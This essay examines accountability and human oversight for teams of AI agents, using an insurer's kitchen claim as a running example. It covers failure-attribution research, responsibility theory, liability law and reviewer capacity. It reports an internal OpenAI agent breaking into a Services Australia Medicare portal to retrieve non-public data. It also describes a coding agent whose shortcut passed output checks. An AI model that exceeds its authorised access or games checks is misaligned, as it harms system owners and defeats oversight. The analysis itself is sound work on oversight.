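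Disagreement also doesn't prove that a failure had several causes, since people may overlook the one that mattered. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) avoids human judgement by using a program to examine 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks. After each step, the program checked whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the right result. In 66 runs, it found a step after which they no longer could. The other 530 had no such step. Presumably many of those agents never did what the task required, so success remained possible until they stopped.

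That result doesn't mean that 530 failures had diffuse causes, because an early misunderstanding can cause a failure without making it unavoidable. On the kitchen claim, the program would probably pick the payment, because until then any agent could have opened the photographs. That answer would be correct by the program's definition, but the head of claims would learn very little from it.

A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the agents again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. EMFA has this weakness because it doesn't rerun the agents with its model's corrections. To test step 31 this way, the insurer would restore the agents to their state just after the summary, change "kitchen floor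 damaged" to "one corner damaged" and nothing else, and let them continue. If they then paid for one corner, the wording probably mattered.

One rerun would not be enough, because agents can behave differently each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) mentions a set of failures where retrying without guidance fixed 6.9%. The insurer would therefore need several reruns with the change and several without it. It could not rerun the repair firm's agent, which belongs to another company, and that agent's recorded replies might make no sense after the change. Reruns have helped only modestly so far, raising exact-step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30% to 33% in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

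*ReplayRCA* also acknowledges that a change that fixes the result need not be the earliest cause. Telling the estimator to open the photographs would have prevented the overpayment, even though the mistake began at step 31. This may not bother the head of claims, who mainly wants to prevent another overpayment. If every agent did its job well, reruns would show that asking about the tiles at any of several steps would have helped. She would then know where she could add a check, but no agent would be at fault.

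For now, whoever is investigating a failure should treat a model's answer as a lead. In and colleagues recommend combining models from different companies, which improved their rankings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model's proposed cause separately from the one a person approves, which matters if the finding will count against someone.

### Changing roles or missing records?

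Chen and colleagues measured the effect of missing records. They ran the same method on the same TraceElephant failures, first with full traces and then without the agents' inputs and the description of the team and its tools. The method's accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%, and its accuracy in identifying the agent fell from 66% to 54%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

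Reid and colleagues treat incomplete records and hard-to-find steps as problems that better record-keeping would solve. Chen and colleagues' results support this for incomplete records, but it seems too optimistic for hard-to-find steps. Even with full traces and the correct answer, Chen and colleagues' best method missed the exact step in two-thirds of failures.

There is much less evidence about changing roles. TraceElephant includes failures from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and Magentic-One, whose agents have fixed roles, on tasks from the same two collections. With full traces, the method found the exact step in 30.6% of Captain-Agent's failures and 30.8% of Magentic-One's, and it identified the responsible agent almost equally often for both. So changing the team between tasks may not make failures much harder to trace if the record describes each team. But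 the systems differ in many other ways, and Captain-Agent's failures don't show what happens when agents change roles during a task.

In Who&When, methods for tracing failures usually do better on the automatically assembled teams than on the fixed one. But the automatically assembled teams' runs are also about a sixth as long, which could easily explain the difference, so this is weak evidence that failures are easier to trace in changing teams.

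Missing records have been shown to make failures harder to trace. Changing roles plausibly does too, but no study has separated the two effects. To do so, researchers would need to give the same tasks to the same models in teams with fixed and free roles, keep complete traces of both, and then remove the same information from each. They would also need to compare runs of similar length.

Fixed roles could help even when records are complete, because they let investigators learn where failures usually start. In LongRCA, an investigator who always named the role most often at fault in each of the five sources would be right 40% of the time without reading any traces. The best method in Zhang and colleagues' tests reached 51%. An insurer that kept the same roles every month could learn similar odds, but it would struggle if agents invented new titles for every claim.

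Fixed duties could also turn some diffuse failures, such as the unasked question about the tiles, into ordinary omissions by one agent.

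## Who answers for what an organisation of agents does?

The £4,800 overpayment cost only the insurer. Suppose instead that the five agents had wrongly refused the claim and left the customer to pay for the floor herself. She needs to know who will pay her and who will explain the refusal, not which agent made the mistake or at which step. This requires principal attribution, which means finding the person or organisation that authorised the agent that acted.

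### From an agent to its principal

The old department's refusal letter had a name and a telephone number at the bottom. With agents, someone has to trace the refusal to the login that entered it, then to an agent, then to whoever started that agent, and finally to a person with the authority to refuse claims.

When agents share a login, the log may not show who is responsible for an action. Suppose the insurer gives all its agents one account on the claims system, because setting up and cancelling an account for an agent that lasts forty minutes is a nuisance. The log correctly shows that "claims-service" refused the claim at 10.42. But agents run by the head of claims and agents run by the motor department both use that account. If both groups were active at 10.42, the log does not show whose agent refused the claim.

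When an agent serves several people, its actions can be hard to trace to one of them, even if it has its own account. The insurer's fraud-checking agent might take requests from the head of claims, who wants honest customers paid quickly, and from the head of fraud, who wants doubtful payments stopped. The log records that the agent blocked a payment, but not which manager it was working for. The agent may even have carried out one manager's request using a power that the other gave it. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy.

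Sometimes nobody recorded the link from an agent to its owner, or the link is out of date. For example, an analyst builds an agent to chase missing invoices, connects it to the claims system and leaves the company. The agent keeps running and starts others when it is busy, and each of those records only the agent that started it. The chain leads back to someone who no longer works there. Giving each agent a separate identity, as Block's Buzz software does, would solve the problem of the shared account but would not solve this one on its own, because an identity leads to a principal only if someone has also recorded who authorised the agent, and for what.

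Principal attribution can be possible even when causal attribution is not. If all five agents clearly worked for the insurer, the customer knows whom to ask, even if nobody ever finds the faulty step.

### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

Knowing the principal doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He would still hold an official responsible if their act or omission contributed to the result and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and several officials can meet that test at once.

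In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, neither can predict it, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite mistake, which is to blame a person for an automated system's failure when they had little control over it. She called such a person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A company anxious to close a responsibility gap can easily create a moral crumple zone. The insurer would do so if it had a junior clerk click "approve" on hundreds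 of refusals a day and then disciplined her for this one.

### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to formalise the responsibility gap as a theorem. They model a group of people and AI agents as a graph, with an arrow wherever one member's output influences another.

The theorem uses two measures of an agent's autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how much of the agent's behaviour comes from its own policy and falls outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the agent's beliefs, measured as information, that its supervisor doesn't share. Multiplying the two gives compound autonomy, which is roughly the part of the agent's behaviour that is both self-directed and opaque. An agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

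Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. They argue that every such loop produces some outcomes that only its members can affect. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model.

An accountability framework gives each member i a share ρᵢ of the responsibility for an outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga require the shares to have four properties.

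| Property | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | ρᵢ > 0 only if i's action changes the probability of the outcome | No responsibility without causal involvement |
| Foreseeability bound | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given i's action and what i knew | No more responsibility than foresight |
| Non-vacuity | At least one ρᵢ reaches a fixed minimum above zero | Somebody carries a real share |
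| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 | No responsibility is left over |

The proof is short. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Every member's view of the outcome depends on behaviour that is partly opaque to them, so Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from taking the rest. Completeness therefore fails whenever n(1 − Λ) < 1, which is the same as

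Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The accountability horizon for a loop of n members is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.667 for a loop of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a hypothetical trading firm with a three-member loop and a Λ of 0.621. The shares of responsibility there can total 1.137, just enough to cover all of it. If the agents' autonomy rises until Λ is 0.70, the shares reach only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audit trails cannot close that gap, because they don't change what anyone could have foreseen. Tools that made the agents more predictable could close it, but the paper counts that as reducing their autonomy.

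If a framework allowed a tenth of responsibility to go unassigned, the horizon for three members would rise only from 0.667 to 0.70. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, but they acknowledge that the simulations only check whether the model is consistent with itself. They have no measurements from a real organisation.

### Problems with the theorem

The horizon rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Adding members therefore makes it easier to assign responsibility in full, the opposite of what Thompson feared, because the model's only test is whether enough small shares add up to 1.

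AI agents can also hold shares of responsibility. If only one of the three members of the trading firm's loop is a person, that person can carry at most 37.9% of the responsibility, so at least 62.1% falls on software that cannot pay damages or lose a job. This would still count as a legitimate framework under the model.

The theorem does not cover loops without people. If nobody replied to the five agents during their forty minutes, they formed no mixed loop, and the paper treats groups without one as governable at any level of autonomy. An insurer that took this as guidance could avoid the horizon by removing its last human reviewer.

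The most serious problem with the model is that it measures foresight by how probable the outcome was. A driver who runs a red light may have a one in a hundred chance of hitting someone. If the driver does hit someone, the foreseeability bound limits the driver's responsibility to 1%, and the rest cannot be assigned to anyone unless many other people contributed. So for rare harms, the required properties can conflict even when no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate framework always exists below the horizon assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is not true when the driver alone caused the harm.

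Common outcomes cause the opposite problem. If the agents refuse nine claims in ten, the head of claims can foresee a refusal with 90% confidence while knowing nothing about how they reason. One of the paper's appendices includes the outcome's ordinary frequency in the limit on foresight, but the step the theorem depends on omits it. The horizon is therefore not the sharp boundary that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that if nobody can bear more responsibility for a harm than they could foresee, and individuals must bear all of it between them, part of the responsibility for some harms will be left unassigned.

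### What liability law does instead

The theorem's foreseeability bound is reasonable for moral blame, and resembles Thompson's condition about ignorance. But the law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may owe compensation even if it took every care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and is best placed to prevent them.

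Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that a framework can avoid the theorem by giving up some of its conditions. It can make a single human overseer responsible regardless of what that person caused or foresaw, which comes close to making the overseer a crumple zone. It can also require only that the group as a whole caused the harm, in which case, they write, the impossibility "dissolves entirely". A company is a group of this kind, and courts have long treated companies as able to owe money.

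They also mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm that it cannot divide. If the insurer and the repair firm had both wronged the customer, she could collect all £4,800 from either, and the two companies could argue afterwards about how to split it. The shares she can enforce add up to more than 1, so this arrangement doesn't fit the model's definition of completeness, even though it covers the whole loss.

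At most, the theorem therefore rules out dividing all responsibility among individuals according to what each did and could foresee. This limits dismissal and imprisonment, because it is unjust to punish people for what they could not have known. It doesn't stop the customer from getting her money. But payment is only part of accountability. A company can pay without explaining anything, and may prefer to keep paying if that costs less than fixing its agents.

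### Making the deploying organisation liable

The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* applied this approach to a chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

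British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "remarkable". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It rested on negligence rather than strict liability, but Moffatt did not have to show how the chatbot worked or which engineer had made the mistake.

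This suits a team that existed for an hour, because the company remains after the team disbands. The customer with the wet kitchen has an even simpler claim, since her policy is a contract with the insurer. If the repair firm's agent misled the insurer's agents about the damage, the insurer still owes her what it promised in the policy and can make its own claim against the repair firm.

People without a contract have a harder time establishing who is liable. Suppose the agents book a repair crew for the wrong day, and the crew floods the flat below. The neighbour has to find out whether the insurer's agent or the repair firm's agent made the booking, and the shared claim file may not show this. Organisational liability still requires principal attribution, even though it doesn't require causal attribution.

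### Naming a person

The insurer could also name a human owner for every agent, so that customers and regulators have someone to question. But if the department handles 600 claims a day with five agents on each, a head of claims who owned them all would take on 3,000 agents a day and see the work of almost none of them. Dividing the agents among junior staff would give each agent an owner with more time but less power to change anything.

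Britain's Senior Managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, makes named people responsible for parts of the business instead. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Insurers must also keep a responsibilities map, a document that describes how the firm is run, who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. "Household claims" can stay in the same place on the map whether a dozen employees or 3,000 short-lived agents do the work. This resembles the fire service, where a function remains when the people holding it change.

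The regime also limits what a named manager has to answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally only if it shows that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. She doesn't need to have foreseen the particular refusal, but she may have to explain why she let agents refuse claims without a check, or why nobody sampled their decisions. This limit protects her from becoming a crumple zone, provided the regulator also considers whether she had the time and authority to do better.

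The European Union's AI Act will require named overseers for some uses of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the systems and generally keep their logs for at least six months.

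Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

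Even then, the kitchen claim would probably fall outside both articles. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and checks on individuals' creditworthiness, but not household claims. The Act also regulates an "AI system" with an intended purpose, a description that doesn't fit well with a team that assembles itself for one claim and exchanges work with another company's agent.

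Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise its advice as limiting risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, so it adds no penalty for an insurer that ignores it. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that, like the AI Act, it assumes that people can be meaningfully accountable if the system is well designed. Given the weaknesses of their theorem, the more practical objection is that an owner who can stop an agent in principle has little control over a team of agents that finishes its work before she opens the file.

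### Agents that explain themselves

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that agents should themselves give accounts to other agents and to people, and demand accounts in return. They draw on the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans, who divides accountability into three phases. First, an actor reports on its conduct to another party. That party then questions the report and hears the actor's defence, and finally reaches a judgement that may bring a sanction.

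All of this could happen within the team's hour. Suppose the insurer's fraud agent refuses the kitchen claim because one photograph is two years old. Before the refusal takes effect, the agent tells the customer why. She replies that she sent the old photograph to show what the floor looked like before the leak. A second agent checks the other photographs, finds the damage, and overturns the refusal. Few human departments could hold a hearing like this for every claim.

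Cranefield and Oren also expect accountability to improve agents' behaviour. They argue that a rational agent will put more effort into goals it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. That is hard to apply to an agent that will end when the claim does, whatever happens. The insurer could only change the next fraud agent's instructions or powers. This is more like repairing a procedure than punishing an employee, but it serves learning from mistakes, one of the purposes Cranefield and Oren list.

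They also suggest that rational agents should avoid one drawback of accountability, which is that people take fewer risks when they expect scrutiny. But agents built on language models may not be rational in the required sense. In Agachan and colleagues' study, teams hedged more when their manager could reject their work.

Their survey takes a useful distinction from Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein's history of public accountability. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to defend their conduct before the assembly ten times a year and were judged on whether they persuaded it. A steward who managed an estate had to produce accounts that an auditor could check against fixed standards. Since a language model can easily write a persuasive account, the insurer should ask its agents for facts it can check against the logs, such as which photographs they opened and which policy clause they applied.

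Even an honest account from the agents does not compensate the customer. Cranefield and Oren's list of possible remedies includes correcting the error, paying for the harm, punishing those responsible and preventing a repetition. Agents can correct errors and perhaps help prevent more, but the money has to come from a person or a company. For a team that lasts an hour, it is probably best to make the insurer liable, make a named senior manager answerable for household claims, and treat the agents' accounts as evidence for both.

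### The breach of the Medicare portal

An incident involving a single OpenAI agent tested several of these arrangements in Australia on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. In the early hours, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

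OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Services Australia's staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

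According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had delayed telling agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A complete account may be better for judging OpenAI, but Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its server, and for the four weeks after 12 August only OpenAI could have told it.

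OpenAI and the Australian government then both had to account for themselves over the breach. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. It named four agencies whose systems the models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The company admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend the hearing (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The minister for government services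 released the emails and text messages because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. On 10 November ministers announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

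The theorem's premise about knowledge matters in criminal law, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access. Here the agent broke in, and OpenAI's staff apparently found out weeks later. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, objected to any defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The review suggested a new offence of failure to prevent, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company foresaw the particular break-in. Like the test for British senior managers, the offence would depend on the precautions people took beforehand.

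Identifying the agent's principal was easy in this case, but only because OpenAI had built the agent, was running it, and reported it. If agents from three companies had entered the portal together, each company might have held only part of the record, and Services Australia would have had to wait for one of them to report the incident.

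## What do people need to see in order to oversee it?

Services Australia heard about the break-in to its portal almost twelve weeks after it happened, too late to stop it. The head of claims can stop a wrong refusal or an inflated payment only if she notices it before it takes effect, and with 600 claims a day she has little time for each one.

### How scientists check an agent's work

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory team gives an agent a task under fixed conditions, lets it finish, and then examines its output, trace and logs to judge whether it worked in a way that scientists would accept. This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer is right.

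One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, it found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer.

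For another task, the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, did a quick check by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can't reveal every mistake. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine.

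Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components: knowledge of what agents can do and how they fail, observation of what they are doing, control over what they may do, and timely intervention when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they observed had concentrated on intervention and, at times, control.

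People can apply these components before, during or after the work. Before it starts, they steer agents with limits and instructions. Ryo's colleagues argued over how much of the scientific method to put in those instructions. An agent given too little guidance fills the gaps with its own assumptions, but scientists who give too much have done most of the thinking themselves. During the work, people can monitor agents and still change the result, but they have to interpret the records as fast as the agents produce them. An audit afterwards gives people more time, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

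These scientists were specialists whose job was to examine agents, and they probably had more time for each task than an insurer's reviewers would. The study shows what careful checking involves, but not how often busy staff manage it.

### The minimum view

The four components don't specify what the head of claims should see on her screen. The mistakes in the laboratory and on the kitchen claim suggest that she needs to see at least six things.

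She needs to see the agents' current goal, because agents turn a request into a plan and may revise it as they work. If the customer reported damage to one corner and the agents are now pricing a whole floor, she can spot the difference easily only if the original request and the current goal appear side by side. She also needs to see who holds which authority now, including which agent can release money, up to what amount, and who gave it that power. A chart made this morning is out of date if one agent passed that power to another ten minutes ago.

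The view should list material changes, which are those that affect someone outside the team, such as a payment, a refusal, a booking or an altered claim file. Drafts and searches can stay in the trace. Each material change needs evidence the overseer can check, such as the photographs an agent opened and the policy clause it applied, because a result can look right even when the method was wrong, as happened in the fruit fly task.

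She also needs a simple map of how work flowed between the agents, because the kitchen claim went wrong when one agent summarised the damage for others. The messages are too long to read for every claim. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

Finally, she needs an effective way to stop the agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual working. They also warn that stopping an agent may leave any agents it has started running unseen. Because a team of agents may finish its work in forty minutes, she could easily press a stop button too late. The insurer probably needs a delay before payments and refusals take effect.

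This view leaves out the agents' own explanations. An investigator may want them later, but they can make reviewers too trusting. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

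In the fruit fly task, by contrast, the team found the mistake only by looking at the process. The difference is probably that Ryo's team compared the agent's steps with a method they already knew. The head of claims could do the same if her screen listed the steps a sound settlement requires, such as comparing the estimate with the photographs, and showed whether an agent had done each one.

But a better interface may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final design, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. It did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident in the agent's answer. Each of these studies had only 12 participants, so the results are tentative.

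### What must travel with the agents' work

Liu proposes an "interface organisation" that could give people much of what they need to see. It connects a group of agents to the people who have to answer for the group's work. It sets which of the agents' outputs may enter people's work, what evidence must accompany them, what uncertainty the agents must disclose, what permissions they have, which traces the company keeps, and where a person must decide.

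At the insurer, the £4,800 figure could then reach the payment stage only with the customer's description of the damage, the photographs that an agent had compared with the estimate, and a note of anything the agents could not confirm. The kitchen claim would have had no photographs to attach, and someone could have asked why. The agents could still divide the work however they liked.

Liu reasons that people pick up much of the context they need from shared history and informal corrections, while agents have to put it in writing. Every handoff between agents adds text to read, may lose detail or shift the meaning, and creates something else to check. Liu calls the total the contextual transaction cost. Requiring full evidence at every handoff would therefore be a heavy burden, and it seems more sensible to require it where the work reaches people. Liu also argues that in law, engineering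 or science, a slightly worse answer with strong evidence may be more useful than a better one that nobody can easily check.

Liu's tests compared types of agent teams and did not include people using such an interface, so they don't show whether it improves oversight. The interface would fail if agents attached the wrong kind of evidence. For example, an earlier agent's summary would have read "kitchen floor damaged" and supported the inflated figure. The insurer should require original documents, such as the customer's form.

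### Who needs to see what

The minimum view suits someone who runs the department. Other people have different decisions to make, and need different parts of it.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they most need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to let a claim continue, change it or stop it | The current goal, who has authority, and the pending changes that need a decision |
| Executive | Whether the agents are doing more than people can oversee | How much work people check, how often they overrule agents, how many errors they miss, and who can spend what |
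| Auditor | Whether the department followed its rules on a past date | Complete, dated records from which the auditor picks the sample |
| Regulator | Whether the insurer treats customers fairly, and who must answer if it doesn't | The responsible manager, patterns of refusals and complaints, serious incidents, and the underlying records on request |
| Person harmed | Whether to accept the decision or challenge it | The decision, the facts and policy clause behind it, and a person who can change it |

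An operator's screen has to leave out most information. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agents running in separate windows. None of the windows shows how one agent's decision affects another's work. Adomaitis suggests learning from strategy games, in which players keep an overview of many moving units and zoom in where they need to act.

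An auditor can't rely on the same screen, because the department chose what to put on it. The customer needs to know that the agents refused her claim because of a two-year-old photograph, so that she can explain why she sent it. A map of handoffs is of little use to her.

Auditors and regulators also need records that other companies hold. The insurer's agents may run on another company's model, and the repair firm keeps its own agent's trace. Passi and Singh recommend that companies secure access to the logs relevant to an incident, the right to an independent assessment, and rules on how long each party keeps records and when it must disclose them, all before they adopt agents. They would also count some failures without visible damage as incidents, including work that departs from the proper method. Under that definition, the laboratory would report the fruit fly shortcut even though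 the answer was acceptable.

### What three reviewers can check

Suppose the 600 claims involve 24,000 agent actions a day, or 40 per claim. Three reviewers each work seven and a half hours and check 90 actions, which gives them five minutes per check. Together they see 270 actions, or 1.1% of the total.

If a share p of all actions are errors, a randomly chosen action is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that a random sample of 270 contains at least one error is therefore

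1 − (1 − p)²⁷⁰.

| Share of actions that are errors | Errors a day | Chance that the day's sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 | 74% |
| 0.05% | 12 | 13% |

Even at the higher error rate, reviewers would see only one or two of the day's 120 errors on average. At the lower rate, an error would take about eight days on average to appear in the sample, and by then the agents would have made about 95 errors.

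Random checks are better for measuring how often agents go wrong. If the reviewers found no errors in 20 days (5,400 checks), the insurer could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.06%, provided the reviewers recognise errors when they see them.

To catch more of the errors that matter, the insurer can sort actions by risk. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people any that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that the riskiest group may be small. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example).

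If the same share applied to the insurer, 192 of the 24,000 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewers could check them all. At an error rate of 0.5%, about one of those 192 would be wrong each day. The reviewers would always check it, whereas random sampling gave them a 1.1% chance of doing so. They would have 78 checks left for the other actions, and a random sample of that size has only a 32% chance of containing an error.

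Anthropic's figure probably makes the insurer's task look too easy. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes, and a model judged which calls were irreversible. The insurer's 600 claims lead to 600 decisions to pay or refuse, already more than twice what its reviewers can check. It would need seven reviewers to check every decision.

The insurer could instead check every refusal and every payment above £5,000, the old adjuster's limit. The £4,800 kitchen payment would then have gone unchecked unless it was picked in the random sample. The insurer should therefore keep some random checks, which could also show whether it has drawn the line between high and low risk in the wrong place.

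### Looking without noticing

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they look at, but people often trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

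Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

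If the insurer's reviewers also recognised only 39% of errors, their chance of noticing at least one error in a random sample of 270 would fall from 74% to 41% at the higher error rate, and from 13% to 5% at the lower rate. Checking claims is different work from programming, so these figures only illustrate how much the reviewers' skill matters.

Time and expertise seem to help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The insurer's five minutes may therefore be too short, although the participants also had to get the code written in that time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. An insurer should therefore probably choose reviewers who know about burst pipes over those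 who know about agents.

Reviewers may lose that expertise if they only approve agents' work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Repeated requests for approval cause fatigue, and people who no longer do the work get less practice at judging it. An adjuster used to learn from hundreds of burst pipes, but a new reviewer may see only agents' summaries of them. Their evidence comes mostly from research into older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, so it is unclear how quickly people who oversee agents are affected.

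They also describe how poor reviewing could make the agents worse. If a company trains agents on reviewers' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents may then produce more of them, which would make the next reviewer less likely to look closely.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An insurer handling 600 claims a day would need people to review 235 claims with the first system and 178 with the second. It would miss this difference in staffing if it compared the systems on accuracy alone.

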